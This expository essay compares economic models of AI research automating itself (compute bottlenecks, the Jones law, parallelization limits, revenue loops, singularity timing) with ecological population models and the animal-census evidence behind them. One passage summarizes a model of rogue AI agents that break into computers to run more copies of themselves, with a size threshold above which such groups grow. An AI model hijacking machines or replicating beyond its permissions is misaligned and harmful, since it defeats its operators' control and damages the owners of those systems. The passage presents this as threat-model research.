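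Manufacturing data also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers who guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times, slightly more than the 5.7-fold ceiling in the table. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, either σ is higher than in manufacturing or better researchers learn more from each experiment, which has the same effect as more compute.

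Companies can also reorganize. Long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher than short-run ones, and the economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because people eventually invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast AI workers might do this in days or weeks instead of decades. They could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early or improve the software around a model instead of the model itself. A shortage of compute stops progress only if it blocks every such route. As in the meadow, the whole can be more flexible than its parts, but it is unclear by how much, since a new research method may need large experiments to show that it works.

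Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 times today's speed or higher. He bases this mainly on which ceilings he finds plausible. The economic estimates he has heard of imply ceilings between about 2 and 100, and he finds anything below 10 implausible and anything below 30 doubtful. He concedes that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling.

He also says the choice between −0.2 and 0 matters little early on, when labor has grown by a factor of 10 to 1,000. That seems right at 10, but at 1,000 the table already shows a threefold difference.

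He puts the overall chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defines such an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without new hardware. At the three- to fourfold yearly progress that Epoch AI reports for AI software, that increase would take roughly eight to ten and a half years. Compute limits could therefore allow a dramatic acceleration and still prevent an explosion by this definition.

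### Research as a set of tasks

The formula has only two inputs, so it can't show what happens when AI takes over only some of a researcher's work. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) divides research into many tasks that people can do, some of which machines can also do. The pace of research depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and a bottleneck parameter that works like ρ. In his main examples this parameter is −1, close to the median in earlier estimates across hundreds of research fields. At that value, the tasks combine as they do in Amdahl's law.

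Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines, which then become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do. Those tasks stop holding up the work, which makes research 1.5 times faster. The laboratory also no longer has to pay for them, so it can buy 1.5 times as much of everything else. Together the two effects make research 2.25 times faster, which is the most that better machines can achieve. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and the rest need equipment like microscopes or particle accelerators, the limit falls to 1.44 times.

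The limit rises quickly as AI takes over more of the tasks that people now do. With infinitely capable AI, it is 4 if AI takes over a quarter of those tasks and 225 if it takes over 90%. The limit equals 1 divided by the square of the share of present spending that goes to the tasks people keep. If people keep a tenth of their tasks, that share is a tenth of two-thirds, or one-fifteenth, so the limit is 15 squared, or 225.

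Jones also calculates that if machines do half of all tasks at the start, AI must take over about half of the human tasks before a tenfold acceleration is possible, however capable it is. With 60% of those tasks automated, reaching tenfold requires machines to become about 100 times more productive. With 80% automated, they need to become only about 10 times more productive, so broad competence can matter more than exceptional ability at fewer tasks.

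There is some historical evidence for strong bottlenecks. Jones observes that his computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. The example is weaker evidence about AI that can do most of an economist's job, because a more general AI might also choose the question, find the data and interpret the answer, which a faster calculator leaves to people. But new tools can also create new human tasks, which would prolong the bottleneck.

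Jones thinks very capable AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because almost all the work is thinking, but might do much less for particle physics or drug development, where experiments make up a large share of the work. AI research has features of both, since much of it is programming but its experiments need chips. Suppose experiments take half of a company's budget and AI makes everything else free. With a parameter of −1, research would become four times as fast if the company could spend the savings on more chips, but only twice as fast if it could not get more chips.

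*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies a similar task model to AI research, with σ between 0 and 1, but deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it covers only the bottleneck from human work. Jones's multiples apply to the moment AI improves. If each advance makes the next one harder, later gains are smaller. His model also takes AI's abilities as given, whereas in a self-improvement loop faster research would raise them further.

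## Economic theory: when automated research speeds itself up

A model of the whole loop also has to describe how the results of research change the amount of research that follows. Most economists who study this start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = θA^(1−β)E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. Dividing by A gives the per-unit growth rate:

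g = θE^λ/A^β

The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because teams working at the same time may make the same discovery, and the duplicate adds nothing. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 52%.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, every doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 24% unless the workforce grows. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data.

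With a constant workforce, progress keeps slowing but never stops. If the workforce grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this result to the whole economy. It assumes that the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and productivity by 1.25%, so λ/β is about 0.3. Estimates of λ/β for AI and other software are higher, mostly around 1 or above.

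### When AI does the research

Suppose AI takes over all the research and runs on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so E grows in proportion to A. (This assumes that methods which make training cheaper also make AI workers cheaper to run, which is not guaranteed.) The growth rate becomes:

g = cA^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1. This r is also the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which explains the threshold. If r is above 1, doubling the effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency, and that more than pays for the next doubling of effort.

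With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15%, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. The series 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … adds up to about 7.7, so infinitely many doublings take about 7.7 times as long as the first. If the first doubling took six months, A would reach infinity in just under four years.

The table compares this case with two others. All times are in multiples of the first doubling.

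| λ | β | r | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 20 | never |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 20 | 101 | never |

With r at 1.5, the first thousandfold improvement still takes a little over half as long as it would at constant speed, a less dramatic speedup than the last column suggests. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, but there is no ceiling on improvement.

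Whether growth accelerates depends on r, but the date of the singularity depends on the difference between λ and β. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) illustrate their mathematics with values from Chan and colleagues, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. (A λ above 1 means that researchers gain more from each other than they lose to duplication.) Here r is only 1.39, but the difference is 0.39 instead of 0.2, so the singularity comes after about 4.2 times the length of the first doubling instead of 7.7 times.

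Li and colleagues also replace smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random. This doesn't change the threshold, but it gives a range of dates for when efficiency becomes infinite. If efficiency initially doubles about every 4.5 months, the smooth formula puts that date at 16.7 months. If each idea adds 1% to efficiency, the date falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If each idea doubles efficiency, that range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months.

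Observers also get less warning when ideas are large. By the formula, an observer who knew the initial rate and the exact strength of the acceleration would need roughly eight or nine doubling-sized ideas to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with a 5% chance of error. By then, only about a tenth of the expected time would remain. With 1% ideas, the observer would need about 130, and about 60% of the time would remain. Real observers don't know the initial rate exactly, and they see papers and product releases instead of ideas, so they would probably do worse.

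### How long each round takes

In the formula, a better algorithm enlarges the workforce immediately. If the first doubling in the example takes six months, the hundredth takes 17 seconds, which seems too short to invent, test and deploy anything.

Ord therefore models the loop as a series of separate rounds. He proves that AI reaches infinite capability in a finite time, a singularity, only if the generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total and capability eventually passes every level. Times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so infinitely many rounds fit into one unit of time. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity.

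The size of each improvement hardly matters to whether a singularity occurs. If generation times shrink fast enough, adding the same small amount of capability in every round is enough, but if they shrink too slowly, no amount of improvement per round is. This is easy to miss in a model that tracks only doubling times, because doubling times can also approach zero when rounds of fixed length bring larger and larger gains.

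A delay in the feedback loop can prevent a singularity but still allow growth that is just as explosive for most practical purposes. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to the Jones law, so that today's research depends on the AI available some months ago. With a three-month delay, only models that existed at the start of a quarter can do that quarter's research, so progress within the quarter is finite whatever r is. But if r is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r over each delay period. At r = 1.5, an AI system 20 doublings ahead of its starting point would be about 30 doublings ahead after three months and 45 after six.

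Ord's own guess is that progress settles into fast but steady exponential growth. This assumes that each round multiplies capability by about the same factor, even though the AI workforce is larger every time. Whether that assumption holds depends on how much more a larger workforce can do in one round.

### Dividing the work

Under the Jones law, enough researchers can make any amount of progress in any amount of time. With λ = 0.6, a workforce about 1.2 million times as large would do six months of research in an hour. Trammell (2026) argues in the Epoch AI report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. His example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times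 over.

He proposes that research, as in Liebig's law, is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing and recombining their work, which he calls parallelization technology. An example is software that lets a team of AI agents work on one project. Agents beyond the number it can coordinate add nothing.

Two things limit how far AI research can be divided into parallel work. Some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and fit their work together.

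What matters for the loop is how quickly the limit rises. Suppose that the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows as A^φ, while the number available grows in proportion to A. Once the limit binds, λφ replaces λ in the growth formula. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 there are three outcomes:

- If φ is 1 or more, the limit never binds for long and the singularity still comes after 7.7 first doublings.
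- If φ is 0.8, growth still accelerates, but the singularity comes after about 18.5 first doublings from the time the limit binds.
- If φ is two-thirds, growth is exponential, and below that it slows down.

These correspond to the three cases Trammell describes, apart from the slowdown at the end. He thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up in the past, when research teams grew slowly. If so, historical estimates of r are weak evidence about a workforce that doubles every few months, because they come from a period when the limit did not bind.

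*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions a more gradual version of the same idea. A growing AI workforce could start with the research that is easiest to divide, so each new group of workers would be less useful than the last. In the example, λ would only have to fall from 0.6 to below 0.4 to end the acceleration.

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything their predecessors knew and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to greatly increase how many can work together, but a single increase raises the limit only once. He notes that copies of one model tend to share the same biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a hundred people would. But each AI researcher may also get smarter, which the number of workers doesn't measure.

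Hardly anyone has measured this. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Each group would need the same amount of time, since otherwise it would be hard to separate crowding from ideas getting harder to find.

### Growth spurts

The Jones law also assumes constant exponents. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and let the elasticities change as AI improves. They multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the products. The total is the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by 1%, and growth accelerates if it is above 1.

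Under the Jones law this total is (1 − β) + λ, or 1.2 in the example. The λ term assumes that a 1% rise in efficiency adds 1% to research effort. But if AI labor and experiments have equal weight, as in the earlier discussion of compute, and the number of experiments is fixed, 1% more labor adds only about 0.5%. The total is then 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9, so growth slows down. This happens even if the elasticity of substitution is 1, and if it is below 1, the 0.5 shrinks further as the AI workforce grows. If better algorithms also reduce the compute needed per experiment in the same proportion, effort rises by the full 1% and the total returns to 1.2. The disputed question of how much compute limits research could therefore determine by itself whether growth speeds up or slows down.

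Falling elasticities also explain the growth spurts described earlier, in which AI improves only one of two training procedures. Cunningham and colleagues write that case as:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two procedures, and AI can improve only A₂. The elasticity of A with respect to A₂ is the second procedure's share of total compute, which falls as AI makes that procedure more efficient.

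Suppose AI can improve a procedure that uses 95 of 100 units of compute. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the growth of overall efficiency changes as follows.

| Improvable procedure | Other procedure | Overall efficiency | Growth rate (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 1 | 100 |
| 35 | 5 | 2.5 | 107 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 65 |
| 1 | 5 | 16.7 | 15 |

Growth accelerates only while the improvable procedure uses more than (1 + β)/(1 + λ) of the compute, which is 87.5% in this example. Its share falls to that level when overall efficiency has risen 2.5-fold, far below the 20-fold ceiling. The growth rate peaks at that point, only 7% above its starting value. Even with Li and colleagues' more explosive exponents, growth would stop accelerating once efficiency had risen a little over threefold.

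The stall lasts until AI learns to improve the other procedure. Real AI research has many more than two parts, so progress could come in a series of spurts. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains in work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new model architectures. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can never become more than twice as fast on that chip.

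Algorithmic efficiency might also accelerate without much effect on the rest of the economy. AI could keep getting better at optimizing algorithms, because each result is easy to score, but improve much less at other work for lack of suitable data.

### The work that people keep

The Jones law treats research effort as a single quantity, so it implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord similarly argues that a model in which A is efficiency describes an explosion of labor, not of intelligence. He regards such a model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming smarter.

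*Efficiency vs Capability* builds its task model into the Jones law, so that progress makes AI workers cheaper and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. As in Benjamin Jones's model, these human-only tasks cap the speed of research. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, halving their share quadruples the cap.

For self-sustaining acceleration, both the effective AI workforce and the ceiling must double more than once each time cumulative research effort doubles. Whichever grows more slowly eventually determines the pace of research. If AI workers come to need less computing power but the human share of tasks shrinks too slowly, people become the bottleneck. If the human share shrinks quickly but each AI worker still needs as much computing power as before, the same computing power has to cover more tasks.

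In this model, growth can accelerate without limit even though AI never fully automates research. People always keep some tasks, but their share has to keep shrinking fast enough, so a large one-time step towards automation would not be sufficient.

### Chips bought with AI revenue

All these models hold the number of chips fixed, but better AI brings in money, and companies spend much of it on chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with technological loops between different fields of research. For example, better software can help people design better chips, which help them write better software. Growth becomes explosive if all the loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if none could do so alone.

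For a similar model, Cunningham and colleagues derive that growth accelerates when the strengths of the feedback loops add up to more than 1. Suppose the software loop has an r of 0.8, so it would slow down on its own. Suppose also that 1% more capability raises revenue by 0.3%, companies invest a constant share of revenue in training chips, and capability rises in proportion to training compute. The revenue loop then adds 0.3, bringing the total to 1.1, and growth accelerates. Chips for experiments and AI workers would add more.

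A shortage of compute can end the acceleration if the stock of chips is fixed, but may only delay it if revenue keeps enlarging the stock. The delay could be long, since chip factories and power plants take years to build. A single company can buy more chips without much effect on their price, but if every AI company tries to do so at once, they mostly bid up the price until chipmakers can produce more.

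Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if task automation advances quickly enough. In one simple simulation, a singularity comes within six years. A strong enough economic loop would accelerate even without better algorithms, because revenue would buy compute for training, which would raise capability and bring in more revenue.

### Amplification that ends

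A loop that starts above the threshold can later fall below it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. A small improvement in AI's research ability makes later research more productive, to the extent that the improvement survives testing and deployment, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas. The reproduction number is the first effect divided by the second. Under the Jones law these effects are λ and β, so the number equals r, but Burtsev lets it change as AI advances.

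A small lead grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Hiring more researchers speeds up the whole process but doesn't change the number in the basic model, because a larger workforce also uses up ideas faster. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether the loop amplifies itself.

The length of a cycle limits how fast a lead can grow. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and an improvement takes half a year to affect research, a small lead takes at least ten months to double, however much research a company does in the meantime.

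Burtsev then assumes that any given approach to AI has a limit, and that ideas become ever harder to find near it. The reproduction number has to fall below 1 before AI reaches the limit, so the amplification is temporary, but it can still matter a great deal. In his scenarios, AI without any feedback takes 24 years to reach a level that represents human ability and 96 years to reach one that represents superintelligence. If the reproduction number rises modestly above 1 for a while, those times fall to about 13 and 25 years, even though the amplification ends well before AI reaches human level. If there is feedback but the number never reaches 1, superintelligence takes 74 years.

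Burtsev chose these values to show different kinds of behavior, not to predict dates. A new architecture or training method could raise the limit and start another period of amplification.

Companies also learn from one another. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain amplification alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. A company that measured only its internal loop would find 0.7 and might wrongly conclude that the process was dying out.

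## Where the ecological and economic models differ

Under the logistic equation, a population stops growing when it reaches its carrying capacity, whereas under the Jones law with a fixed amount of research effort, progress slows but never stops. Even so, the logistic equation can limit growth less than the Jones law does for the first decade or more.

### Growth rate against size

Both equations give a per-unit growth rate g for every size, so they fit on one scale. Let A stand for size in both cases, whether that means a number of animals or algorithmic efficiency, and let it start at 1. If research effort stays constant, the Jones law becomes:

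g = g₀A^(−β)

Its solution is A = (1 + βg₀t)^(1/β), where t is time. A therefore eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/β), which means linearly if β is 1 and quadratically if β is 0.5.

The table shows the growth rate at different sizes, assuming that growth starts at about 100% a year and that the two ecological models have a ceiling of 100.

| Model | A = 1 | A = 10 | A = 50 | A = 100 | A = 1,000 |
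|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 99% | 90% | 50% | 0 | never reached |
| Gompertz | 100% | 50% | 15% | 0 | never reached |
| Jones, β = 0.5 | 100% | 32% | 14% | 10% | 3% |
| Jones, β = 1 | 100% | 10% | 2% | 1% | 0.1% |

In the Gompertz model, each doubling subtracts about 15 percentage points from the growth rate, so the rate reaches zero before the seventh doubling. Under the Jones law with β = 0.5, each doubling reduces the current growth rate by 29%, so the rate never reaches zero.

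The next table shows the size each process has reached after a given time.

| Model | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 60 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Gompertz | 21 | 59 | 94 | 100 |
| Jones, β = 0.5 | 12 | 36 | 121 | 2,601 |
| Jones, β = 1 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 101 |

After ten years the logistic process has almost reached its ceiling, while the two processes without a ceiling are at 36 and 11. The first of these takes 18 years to reach 100, and the second takes 99. A bounded process can therefore stay ahead of an unbounded one for decades, so over the next ten years, how fast growth slows matters more than whether a ceiling exists.

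Early data can also mislead. During the first tenfold improvement, the logistic growth rate falls only from 99% to 90% of its maximum, while the Jones growth rate with β = 0.5 falls by two-thirds. Someone who saw only that stretch would probably guess that the Jones model had a ceiling, although only the logistic model has one.

A better clue is the percentage by which dA/dt changes when A rises by 1%. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes tracking this number to test for runaway growth, but it can also help detect a ceiling. Under the Jones law with constant effort, it stays at 1 − β. Under the logistic equation, it falls from 0.89 when A is at a tenth of its ceiling to zero at half and −8 at nine-tenths. A steady value therefore suggests growth without a ceiling, but Ord warns that no measurement over a limited range can settle what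 happens beyond it.

The Jones law's lack of a ceiling is also an assumption about the shape of the curve rather than a finding from data on AI. Ord calls it a byproduct of the simple power law, since slightly more flexible equations easily produce a plateau. Progress might level off because algorithms approach the best possible ones, or because the systems become too large and complex to improve.

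Burtsev's model, in which each approach to AI has a limit, is close to an ecological one. He measures progress by the logarithm of the cost of a fixed set of research tasks. His equation becomes the Gompertz equation if the feedback from AI is removed and the exponent is changed from 2 to 1.

### Ecological models of AI

The most explicitly ecological model of AI growth concerns rogue agents, not research. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, consider AI agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents:

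g = (κp − μ)/τ

Here p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, κ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, μ is the share of agents lost during each attempt, and τ is the length of an attempt. Larger groups succeed more often because they share discoveries, which produces a strong Allee effect. In one example, 16 agents succeed in 10% of attempts but need to succeed in 20% to replace their losses, so the group shrinks. A group of more than about 463 agents would grow, even though its individual agents are no more capable.

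This model has no ceiling, because Crawley and Tanaka assume that the agents never run short of computers to take over. They note that if computers could run short, κ should depend on the number of agents. If κ fell far enough as the agents multiplied, the model would have both a minimum size for growth and a ceiling.

Other work borrows ecological ideas to study coexistence. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask whether natural selection among AI systems would favor behavior that benefits people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) examines whether a mutually beneficial relationship can last when one side is much more capable. Neither question is about how fast AI research can go.

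A few researchers have fitted population curves to AI progress. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted a sum of logistic curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950. They concluded that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade around 2035–2040 without a fundamental breakthrough. But their count weights minor and revolutionary systems equally, so it is a poor measure of capability.

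*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) used a more relevant measure, the time horizon from the research organization METR, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. The paper's logistic curve grew fastest on June 6, 2025. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling when it grows fastest, so this one left room for only one more doubling, to a few hours. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so they have already passed that ceiling.

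Ge and colleagues offered the curve to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not as a forecast of their own. They also proved that if several technologies each follow an S-curve and their effects multiply, progress can look roughly exponential until the last of them levels off. Continued growth then depends on new breakthroughs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* partly fits this picture. Progress sped up on three of its four measures, apparently because of models trained to reason step by step.

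Fitted ceilings are unreliable even for human populations, which have far longer records. Bradshaw et al. (2026) fitted the same logistic model to two phases of human population growth and got ceilings of 2.5 billion and about 12 billion. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues suggest human population growth as a possible pattern for AI growth in general, but similar curves can have different causes.

Little published work compares a crowded population with automated AI research mechanism by mechanism, so the comparison below is original reasoning, not an established result.

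### Where the analogy holds

The analogy works best for copies of an AI model that share a fixed stock of chips, much as sheep share a pasture. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this competition by dividing all computing power among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. The three shares add up to 1, so one can grow only if another shrinks.

Sheep take months to breed, while a company can start another copy of a model almost immediately. The number of copies can therefore stay close to the most that the chips can support, and change when that maximum changes, rather than climbing slowly along an S-curve.

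Under the logistic equation, if the maximum population, K, grows at a steady rate, a population that could grow twice as fast as K in an empty habitat settles at half of K. It then grows at the same rate as K. A population that could grow a hundred times as fast as K settles at 99% of K. Copies of AI models are like the second population because they can multiply much faster than the stock of chips grows. A growing stock of chips therefore limits how fast the number of copies can rise but sets no fixed maximum.

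In *Agreements Have a Clock*, total computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so if research keeps a constant share of the compute, its pace doubles each year. More capable AI speeds up research further, producing up to ten times as much progress from the same compute.

Human attention is another shared supply. In Lo and Zhao's model, people help restore AI systems after failures, and a growing AI population spreads this help over more systems. Code review at Anthropic became crowded in a similar way.

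### Where it breaks down

Sheep that eat grass leave less for other sheep, but an AI worker that uses an algorithm leaves it intact for every other worker. Competitors can therefore help each other. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, three laboratories first reach superintelligence after 16.5 years if they share few improvements, and after 12.6 years if they share many, even though they put in 20% less effort in the second case.

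The Jones law includes both crowding among researchers, which is reversible, and the depletion of easy ideas, which is permanent. With λ = 0.6, halving the number of researchers raises the output of each by 32%, because they duplicate less of each other's work. This is true density dependence. The exponent β describes the depletion of easy ideas, which cutting staff does not replenish in the way that removing half the sheep from a pasture lets the grass regrow.

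Knowledge also has no natural death rate. Jafari and colleagues model losses of compute, data, energy and capital, but their formula for capability growth has no loss term. If half of a company's chips failed, it could run only half as many AI workers, but its algorithms would be as efficient as before. It could restore the full workforce as soon as it replaced the chips, whereas a herd that lost half its animals would need time to breed.

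Knowledge can still fail to accumulate. Chen and colleagues describe "scientific amnesia" in automated research, in which a system's behavior improves from one campaign to the next but it learns nothing lasting about how to do research. Copies of an AI model are also more exposed to shared failures than most animals. Lo and Zhao point out that the copies may have the same weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and run on the same infrastructure, so one fault can disable many of them at once.

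A third difference is that research can reduce how much of the scarce resource each worker needs. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the number of workers, N, rises in proportion to A. The Jones law then becomes a population equation in which the growth rate, g, is proportional to N^(λ−β). If β is larger than λ, growth slows as N rises, as it does with crowding, but never quite stops. If λ is larger, growth speeds up as N rises.

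Ecologists and economists don't divide neatly over whether a population can raise its own carrying capacity. Cohen's model lets people raise theirs, and *Extreme events in population dynamics with functional carrying capacity* (2012) adds a delay before they do. The population then grows in steps, much as an AI workforce might grow each time a company releases a more efficient model. As in Cohen's model, growth eventually stops only if each additional person raises the carrying capacity by less than one person.

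This is an old dispute. According to The New York Review of Books, Malthus wrote his 1798 warning about population as an answer to Condorcet.

Greater efficiency may not relieve a shortage of chips or power, because cheaper AI can attract so much more use that total demand for them rises. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) cites this rebound effect as one of the feedbacks that could drive demand for AI.

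### What could overshoot

Water fleas can't anticipate a food shortage, but companies can study power forecasts and sign contracts years ahead. *Power Couple?* (2026) models AI developers that consider energy supply when choosing how capable to make their systems. Competition between two developers makes their choices respond more strongly to the amount of renewable power available. Planning around energy supply acts like the immediate brake in the ecological models, which can prevent the swings that a delayed brake causes.

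Plans can also be wrong, especially if several companies build for the same expected customers. Anything that takes years to build and is expensive to abandon could overshoot, such as data centers, power plants and chip factories, along with the debt that pays for them.

Hutchinson's equation gives a rough idea of when to expect this. Suppose that construction takes two years and that companies decide how much to build based only on how much room the market has today. Capacity would then approach its ceiling smoothly only if its growth rate in an empty market were below 18% a year. Above 79% a year, it would go through booms and busts indefinitely. Real companies look further ahead, so these thresholds are probably too low, but they illustrate why fast growth is risky when construction is slow.

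A shortage of infrastructure can also delay the use of a capability without stopping the research behind it. In another of Burtsev's scenarios, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI, and the available power grows by about 25% a year. If there is twice as much power as human-level AI needs when the software first reaches that level, the shortage delays only superintelligence. If there is only three-quarters as much as it needs, the shortage delays both.

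Algorithmic efficiency itself can't overshoot and then fall back under the Jones law, because dA/dt is never negative. Suppose an investment bust halves research effort for three years, after which effort returns to what it would otherwise have been. With λ = 0.6, research runs at 66% of its usual speed during the bust, so three years produce about two years' worth of progress. Investors might lose most of their money, but AI research would be only about a year behind.

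## Historical records of populations and their limits

In the theta-logistic equation, growth slows early if θ is below 1 and very late if θ is well above 1. Ecologists have used thousands of animal counts to find out which pattern is more common. Demographers have fitted similar curves to human populations, and enough time has passed to check some of their forecasts.

### What animal counts reveal

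Sibly and colleagues (2005), in *On the Regulation of Populations of Mammals, Birds, Fish, and Insects*, tried to estimate θ for as many populations as possible, starting with 4,926 series of counts from the public Global Population Dynamics Database. They dropped series that were very short, never varied, contained zeros or showed a clear decline, and then discarded the least precise estimates. In the 1,780 series that remained, θ was below 1 in 78% of cases, with little difference between the four groups of animals. If that is right, growth in most animal populations slows long before they reach their ceilings.

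The individual estimates were much less certain. Only 613 differed significantly from 1, although 581 of those were below it. In a *Comment* on the paper, Getz and Lloyd-Smith (2006) argued that Sibly and colleagues had confused models of continuous growth with models of growth in yearly steps, and that their estimates looked biased. In a second *Comment*, Ross (2006) advised using the results with care. Sibly and colleagues stood by their conclusion in a *Response to comments* (2006).

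Clark, Brook and colleagues (2010), in *The theta-logistic is unreliable for modelling most census data*, found a more basic problem, which is that growth near the ceiling depends almost entirely on the product of θ and g₀, the growth rate in an empty habitat. If g₀ is 40% a year and θ is 1, a population 5% below its ceiling grows by 2.0% a year. If g₀ is 10% and θ is 4, it grows by 1.9%, a difference too small for researchers to detect in a census. At half the ceiling, the two growth rates would be 20% and 9%, but researchers can't observe this difference in a population that stays near its ceiling.

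Clark and colleagues also simulated populations with a known θ to see whether the fitted model would recover it. It almost never did, according to *Fanciful mathematics and ecological fantasy* (ConservationBytes, 2010), a blog post by co-author Corey Bradshaw. Its estimates didn't even reliably show whether θ was above or below 1. The 78% figure is therefore weak evidence of how early real populations slow down.

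Brook and Bradshaw (2006), in *Strength of evidence for density dependence in abundance time series*, tested whether population growth depends on density at all. They compared five models, two without density dependence and three with it, using one series for each of 1,198 species. The three models with density dependence together received about 75% of the statistical support. Support was stronger in longer series, but length alone did not guarantee it. Density dependence had 99.7% support in 104 yearly changes in desert locust numbers, but only 36% in 57 yearly changes in the number of whooping cranes, which have been recovering from near extinction.

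Brook and Bradshaw suggest a reason for such weak results. A series that covers mainly the exponential rise contains little information about the ceiling, even if crowding will eventually slow growth strongly. This is probably the closest parallel to AI progress so far. In their data, average growth was reliably near zero only in populations that ecologists had followed for about 90 generations. If each training run takes three months, AI models can go through at most four generations a year, so 90 generations would take more than 22 years.

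Counting errors can also make crowding look stronger than it is. If a population stays at 100 but someone counts 120 one year and 100 the next, the population appears to shrink just when it is large. In 2012, Jonas Knape and Perry de Valpine tested how much this matters by fitting Gompertz models to 627 series from the same database, with and without an allowance for counting errors. The evidence for density dependence looked strong until they allowed for these errors. At least 45% of the series still showed density dependence after that, but in many of them it was weak and hard to detect. A noisy AI benchmark could mislead in the same way, because a model's lucky high score makes the next improvement look small.

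Predicting future data is a harder test of a model than fitting past data. In *Weak evidence of density dependent population regulation*, Gebreyohannes and Houlahan (2024) used four simple models to predict more than 16,000 populations one year ahead. The models with density dependence did better in four of 14 datasets, but the advantage was not statistically significant in any of them.

In *Weak signals, strong debates*, Johnson (2024) explains why this dispute has lasted so long. He fitted 26 models to 1,020 series of at least 25 years each. The models gave roughly similar estimates of how quickly a population starts to return to its usual level after a disturbance, with an average half-life of about three years, but their long-run results differed. In a model with a steady trend and a memory of one year, 12% of populations were only weakly drawn back to their usual level, compared with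 50% in a model with a memory of four years. Restricting the analysis to series of 60 years or more did not resolve these differences.

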